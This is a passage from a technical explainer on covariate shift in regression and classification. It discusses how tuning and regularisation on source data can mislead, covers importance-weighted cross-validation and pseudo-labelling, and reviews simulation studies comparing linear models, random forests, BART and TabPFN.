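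In this example, using the number of bins that is best for the source gives a target error only about 9 percent above its minimum at any large sample size, because the error curve is flat near its lowest point. The increase grows as overlap shrinks. If 1 percent of source cases and 99 percent of target cases lie on the right, the average ratio is 49.5, the best numbers of bins for source and target differ by a factor of 3.7, and using the source's best number gives about 2.5 times the lowest possible target error.

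Odd numbers of bins do better than the table suggests, for a reason unrelated to overfitting. The target error is 0.019 with three bins and 0.023 with a single bin, which predicts the training average everywhere. A bin centred on the corner of the V pools cases from both arms that have the same outcomes, so the many cases on the left help to predict the few on the right. If the true function were less symmetrical, this advantage would disappear.

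### Regularisation beyond the data

In the earlier example, training inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$ and target inputs are uniform on $[1,2]$. Overfitting is impossible because there is unlimited data and no noise. A tree with equally wide leaves is more regularised when it has fewer leaves, and it predicts the average outcome in its last leaf throughout the target range.

| Leaves | Source error | Target error if the truth is $x$ | Target error if the truth is $1-\lvert x-1\rvert$ |
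|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Regularisation more than triples the target error if the trend continues and cuts it to a quarter if the trend reverses. Tuning on source data cannot show whether regularisation will help, because the two true functions are identical on $[0,1]$. Pulling predictions towards the average means guessing that the true function stays close to the average beyond the data.

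### Why tuning on source data can go wrong

Analysts usually choose settings such as the number of leaves by cross-validation. They split the training data into parts, fit the model on all but one part, score it on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. This estimates error on the source, because every score comes from source cases. According to *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), models tuned this way can be overfitted or overconfident on the target.

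The straight line in the V-shaped example shows the same problem, with a ridge penalty on the slope instead of bins. With 500 cases, the penalty with the lowest source error shrinks the slope from −0.25 to about −0.16 and reduces the target error from 0.046 to 0.034. An infinite penalty, which leaves only the training average, reduces the target error further, to 0.023, but it raises the source error because the slope improves predictions on the left, where most source cases are.

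In that example the target needs more regularisation than the source. Wang (2023), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Kernel Ridge Regression under Covariate Shift*, gives an example of the reverse. The populations are the same as in the V-shaped example, the truth is the smooth curve $\cos(2\pi x) - 1$, and the noise again has variance 1. Wang fitted kernel ridge regression to 250 source cases with three penalties and measured the excess error of each fit:

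| Evaluated on | Penalty 0.0008 | Penalty 0.0032 | Penalty 0.0128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.046 |
| Target | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.100 |

An analyst who tuned on the source would choose the middle penalty and get a target error about 40 percent higher than with the small penalty. This happens because a single penalty smooths more in some places than in others. Wang's penalty is $\lambda \int f'(x)^2\,dx$, and the resulting fit is roughly a weighted average over a neighbourhood of width $\sqrt{\lambda/p(x)}$, where $p$ is the source density. With the middle penalty, the width is about 0.04 on the left and 0.10 on the right, a ratio of $\sqrt5 \approx 2.2$. The width should increase where source cases are scarce, but for a smooth curve the best width grows only like $p(x)^{-1/5}$, which gives a ratio of 1.4. The fit is therefore too smooth on the right, where most target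 cases are. Bins have the opposite fault because their width does not change with the density.

Shrinkage does similar damage in boosted trees. XGBoost divides the sum of the residuals in a leaf by the number of cases plus a penalty. With a penalty of 10, a leaf with 200 cases keeps 95 percent of its average residual and a leaf with 5 cases keeps a third. Later trees make up part of the difference, but early stopping limits how much. If the small leaf holds patients who are rare in the training data but common in the target, the model's predictions for them are too close to the training average.

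A ridge penalty on a correct linear model has the same effect at unusual inputs. If the true function is $-x$ and the penalty shrinks the slope by 20 percent, the resulting error grows with the squared distance from the source mean, so it averages 0.0022 over the source and 0.0067 over the target.

### When source tuning gives the right penalty

Under some conditions the shift makes shrinkage more costly without changing the best amount of it. Suppose a linear model is correct and its inputs are uncorrelated, with source variance $s_j$ and true coefficient $\beta_j$ for input $j$. If ridge regression adds its penalty, with strength $\lambda$, to the average squared error instead of the sum, the expected squared error of its estimate of that coefficient is approximately

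$$\frac{\lambda^2\beta_j^2 + s_j\,\sigma^2/n}{(s_j+\lambda)^2},$$

where the first part of the numerator comes from shrinkage and the second from noise. The minimum is at $\lambda = \sigma^2/(n\beta_j^2)$, and the source variance has dropped out. The target error is a sum of these terms, each multiplied by the target variance of its input. If all coefficients have the same size, every term has its minimum at the same $\lambda$, so the weights make no difference and the best penalty is the same for every target.

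Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, prove a general version for correlated inputs and random coefficients that have no preferred direction. With $d$ inputs and a total squared coefficient size of $\alpha^2$, the best penalty is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{d}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\alpha^2}$$

for any source and target covariance. Tuning on source data is then safe. Patil and colleagues add that coefficients without a preferred direction are generally not realistic, and it is easy to see how the result fails. With $n = 100$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, a coefficient of 1 has its best penalty at 0.01 and a coefficient of 0.1 has its best at 1. A single penalty has to compromise, and the right compromise depends on which input varies more in the target.

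The target matters even more in flexible models. Wang cites a result for his kernel with a uniform source, where the best penalty is of order $(\sigma^2/(R^2n))^{2/3}$ if the target is also uniform and $\sigma^2/(R^2n)$ if it is a single point. Here $R$ limits how rough the true function can be. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\sigma = R$, these penalties are about 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

### Importance-weighted cross-validation

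Sugiyama and colleagues proposed a correction in 2007. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) gives the version that leaves out one case at a time, and *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023) the version with larger parts. The analyst first estimates the density ratio $w$ from source and target inputs, and splits the source data into parts. For each candidate setting $\lambda$, the analyst fits the model on all parts but one, predicts the outcomes in the part left out, and multiplies each squared error by the density ratio at that case. The score of the setting is

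$$\hat R(\lambda) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\big(y_i - \hat f_\lambda^{(-i)}(x_i)\big)^2,$$

where $\hat f_\lambda^{(-i)}$ is the model fitted without the part that contains case $i$. The setting with the lowest score wins. With these weights, the score estimates the error on the target instead of the source. The correction changes only the choice of setting, and the final fit may weight its training cases or not.

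Weighting makes the score noisier. A common way to measure this is the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, which is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative as the weighted sample. In the V-shaped example, 500 source cases have an effective sample size of about 119. If only 1 percent of source cases lie on the right and 99 percent of target cases do, it falls to about five, which is too few to choose between settings.

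The errors in the score are also skewed. Suppose the source and target are normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 and 2 respectively. Half of the target lies above 2, but only 2.3 percent of the source does. A validation part of 50 cases has a 32 percent chance of containing no case above 2, and the score then leaves out half of the target population. Occasionally a validation part contains several such cases, and the score is far too high. *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) examines this skewness and its effect on the choice of model.

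Analysts can make the score less variable in several ways. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) adds a control variate, a correction term with a known average. The true weights average 1, so if the weights in a sample average 1.3, the score is probably too high and the correction lowers it. Cross-validation picked better settings with this correction than with the plain weighted score. Xu and colleagues, in their work on several sources, cap the largest weights when they fit the candidate networks, but compare the candidates on separate data with uncapped weights, because a cap would bias the comparison towards models that do well where the source data are dense.

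The best weighting strength for the training loss depends on the severity of the shift, the noise and the degree of misspecification, none of which an analyst knows precisely. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* therefore averages models fitted with different strengths instead of choosing one.

None of these versions helps where the source has no cases, because there is then no held-out error to weight.

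### Tuning with imputed outcomes

Wang's method needs no density ratio. It uses target inputs without outcomes and fills in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions, called pseudo-labels. The steps are:

1. Split the source data at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, fit kernel ridge regression with a range of penalties, each double the one before. These are the candidates.
3. On the second half, fit one more model with a very small penalty, of order $1/n$. This is the imputation model.
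4. Predict an outcome for every target input with the imputation model.
5. Choose the candidate whose predictions on the target inputs have the smallest average squared gap from the imputed outcomes.

It may seem odd to grade models against another model's guesses. Write $\tilde f$ for the imputation model and $\hat f_\lambda$ for a candidate. Averaged over the target inputs, the criterion splits into

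$$\overline{(\hat f_\lambda - \tilde f)^2} = \overline{(\hat f_\lambda - f)^2} \;-\; 2\,\overline{(\hat f_\lambda - f)(\tilde f - f)} \;+\; \overline{(\tilde f - f)^2}.$$

The first term is the error that the analyst wants to minimise, and the last is the same for every candidate. The middle term distorts the comparison if the imputation model is biased, because candidates with the same bias then score too well. Random errors in the imputation model mostly cancel in that average, provided they are independent of the candidates, which is why the method splits the data. A small penalty makes the imputation model erratic but nearly unbiased, so it is good for comparing candidates, though it would be a poor choice for the final predictions.

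Wang's simulation used two halves of 250 source cases each and 500 target inputs. The candidate models had penalties from 0.0002 to 1.6384. The method chose a model that fit better on the right half of the input range than the one chosen by validation on source data, and it came close to a choice made with the true outcomes.

The accompanying theorem measures the source data by its effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$, the number of target cases with outcomes that would be equally informative. If the density ratio never exceeds $B$, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is at least $n/B$, so the 500 source cases in the V-shaped example are equivalent to at least 100 target cases. Up to logarithmic factors, the method's error is at most that of kernel ridge regression with the best penalty on $n_{\text{eff}}$ target cases, plus a selection error of order $1/n_{\text{eff}} + 1/n_0$, where $n_0$ is the number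 of target inputs. The theorem assumes that the kernel can represent the true regression function. Outside the range of the source data, the imputed outcomes are themselves extrapolations, so the method tends to select the candidate that extrapolates most like the imputation model.

### Models that fit the noise exactly

The advice to regularise seems to conflict with theoretical work on benign overfitting, in which a model with more parameters than training cases fits every training outcome exactly, including the noise, and still predicts well. Several papers examine whether this also happens under covariate shift.

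Ordinary linear regression gives the baseline. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, give its exact excess error for a correct model with $d$ normally distributed inputs centred on zero, when $n > d+1$:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n-d-1}\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_P^{-1}\Sigma_Q\big).$$

This is the earlier trace formula with $n - d - 1$ in place of $n$. With 100 cases and no shift, the error is $0.11\sigma^2$ for 10 inputs and $10\sigma^2$ for 90, so a linear model can also overfit badly. A shift that doubles the trace doubles both errors.

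Tripuraneni and colleagues then study random feature regression, a neural network with one hidden layer whose inner weights stay at their random starting values, so that training sets only the output weights, with a ridge penalty. The number of inputs $d$, cases $n$ and hidden units $N$ all grow in fixed proportion. The inputs are normal and the truth is linear. A shift counts as hard if it moves variance towards the directions in which the source varies least. If source and target have the same total variance and $N > n$, with a penalty close to zero, Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that the target error and the gap between target and source error never grow as units are added. The two errors also lie on a straight line,

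$$\text{target error} = E_0 + c \cdot \text{source error},$$

with $c \ge 1$ for a hard shift, as the network grows. Recht and colleagues had seen a pattern of this kind in image classifiers, where a gain of 1.0 percentage points on the original test images tended to go with a gain of 1.7 points on a newly collected set.

This is weaker support for flexible models than it seems. When $d$ and $n$ grow in proportion, a random feature model can learn only the linear part of the true function. With unlimited units, it has the same error as linear ridge regression with penalty $\gamma/\rho + \omega$, where $\gamma$ is the explicit penalty and $\rho$ and $\omega$ are constants of the activation function, with $\omega$ larger for more curved activations. The large network is robust because it behaves like a well-regularised linear model. The theorem also applies only when $N > n$. The error peaks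 sharply near $N = n$, so going from a small network to a medium-sized one can increase it.

The same paper compares a penalty tuned on the source with one tuned on the target. In small networks under hard shifts, the best penalty for the target was much larger. With unlimited units the two coincide, and the best total penalty is simply the noise variance. Patil and colleagues later dropped the assumptions of normal inputs and a linear truth, and studied ridge regression directly. With fewer inputs than cases, covariate shift never makes a negative penalty best. With more inputs than cases, it can. When the source varies equally in all directions and there is no noise, the condition is

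$$\beta^\top\Sigma_Q\,\beta > \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_Q)}{d}\,\lVert\beta\rVert^2,$$

which means that the target varies more than average along the direction of the true coefficients. With too few cases to pin down all the coefficients, even a fit without a penalty shrinks them, and a negative penalty undoes part of that shrinkage.

Patil and colleagues also predicted the value of handwritten digits from images, and removed some digits from the test set to create a shift. The best penalty fell from 1.03 with all digits to 0.48 without fours, 0.00 without threes and fours, and −0.48 without twos, threes and fours. Selecting test cases by outcome is not pure covariate shift, but it comes close here because an image nearly always determines its digit.

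Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, ask when a shift hurts a linear model that fits all its training outcomes exactly. Among the many coefficient vectors that do so when $d > n$, they take the one with the smallest sum of squares. Benign overfitting requires a source with a few major directions, $k$ in number, that have large variance, and a great many minor directions with small variance. The minor directions absorb the noise, and each carries so little of it that predictions hardly change. If $\lambda_i$ are the source variances in order of size, the measure of how many minor directions there are is

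$$R_k = \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

Let the target multiply the variance of every major direction by $a$ and of every minor direction by $b$. In units of the noise variance and up to constants, the variance of the fit is

$$\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R_k} \;\text{ on the source}, \qquad a\,\frac{k}{n} + b\,\frac{n}{R_k} \;\text{ on the target}.$$

For 1,000 cases and ten major directions, the formulas give:

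| Minor directions, $R_k$ | Source | Target with $a = 2$, $b = 0.1$ | Target with $a = 0.5$, $b = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.110 | 0.030 | 0.305 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.008 |

With 10,000 minor directions, most of the error comes from noise stored in them, so the effect of a shift depends mainly on $b$. With a million, the effect depends mainly on $a$, as in ordinary regression on ten inputs. The same shift can therefore lower the error of one interpolating model and raise that of another.

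Mallinar and colleagues assume that source and target vary along the same directions. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, allow any target covariance. Their bound on the variance is, up to a constant,

$$\sigma^2\left[\frac{\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_{P,k}^{-1}\Sigma_{Q,k}\big)}{n} + \frac{n}{R_k}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_{P,-k}\Sigma_{Q,-k}\big)}{\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_{P,-k}^2\big)}\right],$$

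where the subscript $k$ marks the major directions and $-k$ the minor ones. The first term is the familiar trace, restricted to the major directions. The second stays small if the target's overall variance in the minor directions is no larger than the source's, however the target distributes it among them. In simulations with shifts that multiplied either factor by up to 100, the error of the exact fit still fell roughly like $1/n$, from a higher starting level.

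Noise fitted in directions where the source varies little can add a lot of error when the target varies widely in them. Tang and colleagues construct a source with $k$ major directions of variance 1 and about $\sqrt n$ minor directions of variance about $1/\sqrt n$, and a target with variance 1 in all of them. Only the major directions affect the outcome. For a penalty $\lambda$ well above $1/\sqrt n$, noise in the minor coefficients adds about $\sigma^2/(n\lambda^2)$ to the target error, and shrinkage of the major coefficients adds about $\lambda^2\lVert\beta\rVert^2$. The sum is smallest at $\lambda$ of order $n^{-1/4}$, where both terms are of order $1/\sqrt n$. Tang and colleagues prove that no ridge penalty achieves a better rate.

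Principal component regression does better than ridge regression in this example. It estimates the $k$ directions in which the source inputs vary most, discards the rest, and runs ordinary regression on what remains. Its error is of order $1/n$, and in the simulations it fell like $n^{-0.99}$, compared with $n^{-0.48}$ for ridge regression with the best penalty. The improvement depends on the minor directions having no effect on the outcome, which is very hard to test with source data. With $n = 10{,}000$, a true coefficient of 0.5 on one minor direction would add 0.0025 to the source error of principal component regression and 0.25 to its target error.

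Whether these results carry over to trained neural networks depends more on the number of inputs than on the number of weights. Mallinar and colleagues trained three-layer networks on synthetic data until they fitted the noisy outcomes almost exactly. With more inputs than cases, the networks gained and lost accuracy under the shifts where the linear theory predicts gains and losses. With fewer inputs than cases, both kinds of shift raised the error above its source level, including the kind that the theory predicts should lower it. Network width did not change either result. The intensive-care models described earlier had 28 inputs and more than 25,000 patients, so they fall into the second group, where a network that fits the noise has no large set of minor directions across which to spread it.

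## What do synthetic experiments show?

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true function and both input distributions, so the shift is a pure covariate shift and the excess error can be computed. Neither is possible with real populations. But these choices can determine in advance which method performs best. Random forests perform best in one of the experiments below and worst in another, largely because of the true function in each.

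### Shifts along a flat direction

Bayram and Ahmed (2023), in *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, trained five classifiers on 20,000 cases with two independent inputs, each following a standard bell curve. Besides logistic regression and a random forest, they used a support vector machine and k-nearest neighbours, which both classify a case by its similarity to training cases, and naive Bayes, which fits a separate bell curve to each input in each class. All five ran with the default settings of scikit-learn, a Python library. Bayram and Ahmed then tested them on 20,000 fresh source cases and 20,000 cases from a shifted population, in twelve combinations of rule and shift. The probability of a positive outcome followed one of two rules,

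$$\tfrac12\big(1+\tanh(\min(0,x_1)+4x_2)\big) \quad\text{or}\quad \tfrac12\big(1+\sin(\min(0,x_1)+2x_2)\big),$$

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

The forest lost between 0.1 and 2.1 percent of its source accuracy, and in eleven of the twelve experiments it lost less than any other method. Logistic regression lost between 0.7 and 35 percent. In the hardest experiment, $x_1$ moved up by 4, $x_2$ moved down by 1, and both varied more than in the source. The forest's accuracy fell from 0.996 to 0.975, and logistic regression's fell from 0.82 to 0.53.

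Both rules suit a forest. When $x_1$ is positive, $\min(0,x_1)$ is zero, so the outcome no longer depends on $x_1$. Whenever Bayram and Ahmed shifted the mean of $x_1$, they moved it upwards by three or four units. Beyond the training data, a forest keeps predicting the value it learned at the edge, which is correct as $x_1$ increases.

Logistic regression fits one straight boundary between the classes. Under the tanh rule, the true boundary slopes for negative $x_1$ and is level for positive $x_1$, so the fitted boundary slopes everywhere, about half as steeply as the true one does for negative $x_1$. When $x_1$ shifts up by 3, the fitted boundary lies about 0.27 below the true one on average, and about 11 percent of cases fall between them. In that experiment, logistic regression lost 8.7 percent of its accuracy and the forest lost 0.1 percent.

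The experiments also had no label noise. If the outcomes had been drawn at random with the stated probabilities, no classifier could have exceeded about 93 percent accuracy on the source under the tanh rule. The forest reached 99.98 percent, so each case must have received its more likely label. With 20,000 noise-free cases and two inputs, a flexible model has almost nothing to overfit.

The stated design alternates the two rules from one experiment to the next, but the reported accuracies do not match that design. Logistic regression scored about 0.98 on source cases in the first six experiments and about 0.82 in the last six, although the source population never changed. The first six probably all used the tanh rule and the last six the sine rule. The forest's lead does not depend on this, but the effect of each kind of shift is hard to determine from the results.

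With four inputs, the rules were

$$\tfrac12\big(1+\tanh(\min(0,x_1)-x_2+2x_3+2x_4)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12\big(1+\sin(\min(0,x_1)+4x_2-3x_3+2x_4)\big).$$

Two of the six experiments shifted only the means of $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$, by −2, −1 and 1. Two widened the distribution without changing the means, and two shifted the same means and also widened and rotated the distribution. The table gives accuracies for the four experiments that shifted the means.

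| Rule | Shift | Logistic regression, source | Logistic regression, target | Forest, source | Forest, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | Averages | 0.969 | 0.966 | 0.977 | 0.934 |
| tanh | Averages, spread and rotation | 0.970 | 0.967 | 0.976 | 0.930 |
| sine | Averages | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.917 | 0.784 |
| sine | Averages, spread and rotation | 0.503 | 0.498 | 0.920 | 0.654 |

The four-input tanh rule is almost linear because the bend in $x_1$ contributes little to it. The forest did slightly better than the linear model on the source but three to four points worse on the target, so an analyst who chose between them using held-out source cases would have picked the model that did worse on the target.

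Under the sine rule, the classes alternate in stripes about 0.6 standard deviations wide, so a single straight boundary misclassifies about half the cases. Logistic regression lost less than 1 percent of its accuracy because it was already performing near chance. Ranking by percentage lost puts logistic regression far ahead of the forest, even though the forest was still 16 to 29 points more accurate on the target.

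The forest may have done worse with four inputs simply because the boundary slants across three of them. A tree can only approximate such a boundary with a staircase of single-input cuts, and the steps get coarse where source cases are rare. Bayram and Ahmed instead suggest that the cause is scikit-learn's default, which lets each split choose among only the square root of the number of inputs. This seems unlikely, because the default allows one candidate per split with two inputs and two candidates with four, which is half the inputs in both cases.

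The experiments also measured each model's accuracy separately where the density ratio is at most 1 and where it is above 1. In the last experiment in the table, the forest's accuracy was 0.92 in the first region and 0.60 in the second, while logistic regression's was 0.50 in both. With a large noise-free sample, the forest's errors were mostly in places where the source data had too few cases to show the stripes.

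Which inputs shift can matter as much as how far they shift. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) tested neural networks on synthetic data, image benchmarks and tasks learned from demonstrations, and found that they withstood shifts in simple features better than shifts in complex ones. The paper's theory covers predictions of the form $f(x)+g(y)$, where $x$ and $y$ are two groups of inputs and one shifts more than the other. It gives a much better guarantee than a bound based on the joint density ratio of all the inputs.

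### Curved functions with good overlap

In *TabPFN*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of flexible model, which needs no training on the data at hand. The model, also called TabPFN, is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with about 7 million weights. Its developers trained it once on about 130 million artificial datasets. Given a new training set and a new input, it returns a distribution for the outcome that approximates the Bayesian prediction under a prior over such datasets. The artificial datasets were generated from networks of linked variables, where the links are neural networks or decision trees.

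Zhang and colleagues repeated Wang's simulation of pseudo-labelling, which has the same source, target and noise as the V-shaped example. They used between 500 and 1,100 source cases, 10,000 target cases and 500 repetitions. They compared TabPFN with Wang's method, a version of Wang's method that used the true function to choose the penalty, boosted trees tuned by five-fold cross-validation, and boosted trees weighted by the true density ratio. TabPFN used only the source data and made no adjustment for the shift.

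TabPFN had lower error than Wang's method on four of the five true functions, all but the V-shaped function of the worked example. On those four, with 800 or more source cases, it matched or beat even the version that was given the true function.

The comparison doesn't include linear regression, but the formulas in the earlier sections give its approximate error. The table shows its excess error on the target with 500 source cases, alongside the errors of the ten equal bins from the worked example and a model that always predicts the training average.

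| True function | Straight line | Ten bins | Training average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\cos(2\pi x)-1$ | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| $\sin(2\pi x)$ | 0.29 | 0.07 | 1.04 |
| $\lvert x-\tfrac12\rvert-\tfrac12$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| $\min(1,\lvert 4x-1\rvert)+\min(1,\lvert 4x-3\rvert)-2$ | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| $x\sin(4\pi x)$ | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

Untuned bins beat the line on every function except the V, where the two perform about equally. On the cosine, the line does worse than a flat line because it extends the left half's downward trend into the right half, where the curve rises. All five functions change direction at least once inside the range, and the density ratio never exceeds 5. A straight line cannot do well under these conditions, so adding linear regression to the study would have shown little about linear models in general.

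The V is also the weakest signal of the five. Its values vary by only 0.02 around their average, against a noise variance of 1, so the training average does best. Heavy smoothing works well on a function like this, which may be why TabPFN lost its lead there.

### Real records resampled to create a shift

Resampling lets researchers create covariate shift without inventing an outcome function. They draw the source and target data from one set of records, using different selection probabilities that depend only on the inputs. Both populations therefore keep the relationship between inputs and outcome found in those records.

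*Covariate shift*, a tutorial on Gaël Varoquaux's website, creates covariate shift in PhysioNet records of intensive-care patients, some of whom had sepsis. It draws 15,000 source patients, favouring those who waited longest between hospital admission and intensive care. It then draws 8,000 target patients from the rest, favouring those who entered intensive care immediately. Both groups cover the full range of waiting times, and the other inputs differ little between them.

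| Model | AUROC, source | AUROC, target | Average predicted risk, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.592 | 0.496 | 3.0% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.601 | 0.576 | 4.3% |

The true sepsis rate was 4.0 percent in the source, where both models predicted the average correctly, and 5.0 percent in the target. The source scores come from 4,500 held-out patients, only 178 of whom had sepsis, so each score has a standard error of about 0.02. The drop in gradient boosting's score could be due to chance, but the drop in logistic regression's score is about 3.5 times its standard error.

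The cause is again the V-shaped relation between waiting time and risk. In these records, risk is higher after long waits and also rises sharply for patients who go straight to intensive care, probably because they are the sickest on arrival. Logistic regression fitted a single trend in which risk falls as waits get shorter, so it predicted the lowest risk for the patients whose risk was highest. Gradient boosting had learned the rise from the few source patients admitted at once. With the tutorial's sampling weights, the fifth of patients with the shortest waits makes up about 1 percent of the source but about half of the target.

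The tutorial clearly shows how a linear model can fail, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens. It shifts the one input whose effect has a sharp bend and doesn't give logistic regression a curved term for that input, which might have let it match the flexible model. Both models were also poor to begin with, since an AUROC of 0.60 is not far from guessing.

Zhang and colleagues used two engineering datasets: 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections (airfoils), with five inputs, and 1,030 measurements of concrete strength, with eight inputs. They trained on 70 percent of the cases and drew the target sample with replacement from the other 30 percent, with probabilities proportional to $e^{x^\top\beta}$. The sampling favours high values of inputs with positive entries in $\beta$ and low values of those with negative entries. They used two such shifts and ten repetitions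 for each dataset.

| Dataset and shift | Kernel ridge, pseudo-labels | XGBoost | Weighted XGBoost | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil, first | 14.1 | 11.6 | 11.7 | 3.1 |
| Airfoil, second | 9.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Concrete, first | 97.2 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| Concrete, second | 120.6 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 5.0 |

The figures are mean squared errors on the target, including noise. TabPFN had the lowest error in all four settings. Weighting XGBoost by the density ratio made no clear difference, since the weighted and unweighted errors were always within about one standard error of each other. Kernel ridge regression did worst, even in a second version whose penalty Zhang and colleagues chose using the target outcomes, so its kernel, which treated all inputs alike, was probably a problem as well as its penalty.

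The first airfoil shift, $\beta = (-1,1,-1,1,-1)$, is severe. If the inputs were independent and normal, each input's mean would move by a full standard deviation, and the 451 available test cases would have an effective sample size of only about 3. Real inputs have shorter tails, so the actual effective sample size is higher, but a few cases still dominate the target. XGBoost's error under this shift has a standard error of 3.9, a third of the error itself. The study includes neither linear regression nor a random forest, so it can't show whether a linear model would have suited the airfoil or concrete data.

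### Targets beyond the training data

When the target inputs extend beyond the training data, the direction of the true function matters more than the amount of noise. Buriticá and Engelke tested their progression method against a random forest, a local linear forest and engression, the neural network method that learns the whole distribution of outcomes. The 1,000 training cases had a single input drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with heavy tails. The true function was a square root mirrored around zero, a quadratic or a cubic. The test inputs were evenly spaced and extended to 22 or more, a value that at most one in 10,000 draws would exceed. The largest of 1,000 draws is typically about 12, so about half or more of the test points lay beyond the training data.

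The forest did worst, the local linear forest did clearly better, and engression and progression did best. However, engression underestimated the slope of the cubic.

With two inputs, the true function was

$$4\,\mathrm{sign}(x_1)\sqrt{|x_1|} + \frac{x_2^3}{20},$$

with noise of standard deviation 2. Buriticá and Engelke shifted the average of $x_2$, widened both inputs, or made them strongly correlated. The forest had the highest error under all three shifts, and progression had the lowest.

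Their last test used a standard benchmark with five inputs,

$$10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20\big(x_3-\tfrac12\big)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5.$$

Progression assumes that effects are additive, which the product $x_1x_2$ violates, but both progression and engression still beat the two forests. When the average of $x_4$ shifted, the local linear forest also had a fairly low error because the effect of $x_4$ is linear.

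Most of these functions keep growing with distance from the centre of the data, so flat extrapolation was bound to do worse. A true function that levels off, such as $\min(x,1)$ in the earlier example, would have favoured the forest. Buriticá and Engelke did not include plain linear regression, which would have extrapolated the $x_4$ trend as well as any method but missed the sine and the quadratic.

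Bargagli-Stoffi, Landry and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning*, varied the overlap between source and target. They gave each source sample 200 cases with four inputs and mixed in 100, 50 or no cases from the target distribution. They compared BART, BART weighted by an estimated density ratio, and a random forest on 150 target cases, with 40 simulated datasets per overlap level.

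Weighting raised BART's average error at the two higher levels of overlap and reduced it at the lowest level, where all errors were higher. The forest performed about as well as unweighted BART, though the gap between them was slightly larger at the lowest level.

The true function starts from

$$3+\sin(x_1)+\log(1+x_2^2)+0.5\,x_3x_4+x_2\,\mathbf 1\{x_4>2\},$$

and the last term shows why overlap mattered so much. It adds $x_2$, which averages 9 in the target, whenever $x_4$ exceeds 2. That happens for 65 percent of target cases but only 8 percent of cases from the source distribution. With no target-like cases mixed in, a model has about 17 cases from which to learn a jump that affects two thirds of the target. With 100 mixed in, it has over 70.

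The simulation favours trees in one respect. Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues fitted BART to noisy values of the formula on the target, then used BART's predictions, rather than the formula itself, as the true function. The true function is therefore a sum of trees, with flat steps everywhere. They doubt that this affected the comparison much. It probably has little effect on the ranking of BART against a forest, since both are built from trees, but it would have put a linear model at a disadvantage if they had included one.

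### Linear truths

When the truth is a weighted sum of the available features, linear regression has no bias anywhere, and a flexible model can match it only by learning the same sum. In the worked example, the line beat even well-tuned bins when the truth was $-x$. A simulation with a linear truth therefore measures how much worse a flexible model predicts when flexibility is unnecessary, but not how often real relationships are linear.

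Zhang and colleagues tested TabPFN version 2 on data from a linear model with 100 inputs, all with a coefficient of 1, and no covariate shift. TabPFN did substantially worse than ordinary least squares, and its error did not fall with more data. They suspect that such dense linear relationships are rare in TabPFN's artificial training datasets. If so, this gap in its prior acts like misspecification, causing error that a larger sample doesn't remove. The developers have since released three newer versions.

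Even when the true relationship is linear, a linear method does not always predict best. Zhang and colleagues also simulated data with 50 or 500 cases, no shift, and 100 inputs of which only a few mattered. They compared TabPFN with LASSO, a linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to zero. TabPFN tended to have the lower error when up to ten inputs mattered, and LASSO when more did. LASSO shrinks the coefficients it keeps, while TabPFN had apparently learned from its artificial training datasets that a few large effects are common.

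BART performs poorly when the true relationship is linear and the covariate shift is strong. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) simulates generalizing a small trial's results to a target population of patients in health records. With 100 trial patients, BART's estimate of the average treated outcome in the target population was off by 1.07 on average. Its 95 percent intervals had an average width of 1.13 and contained the true value in 6 percent of simulations. With 150 trial patients and more records, the estimate was off by 1.54 and the intervals contained the true value in 3 percent of simulations. In the nonlinear scenarios, the intervals contained the true value in 48 percent of simulations, partly because they were about twice as wide.

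These errors in a population average have the same source as errors in predictions for single patients. BART's predictions level off beyond the range of the trial patients while the true trend continues, so the individual errors all have the same sign and don't cancel in the average. The intervals stay narrow there for the same reason as in the XBART experiments described earlier.

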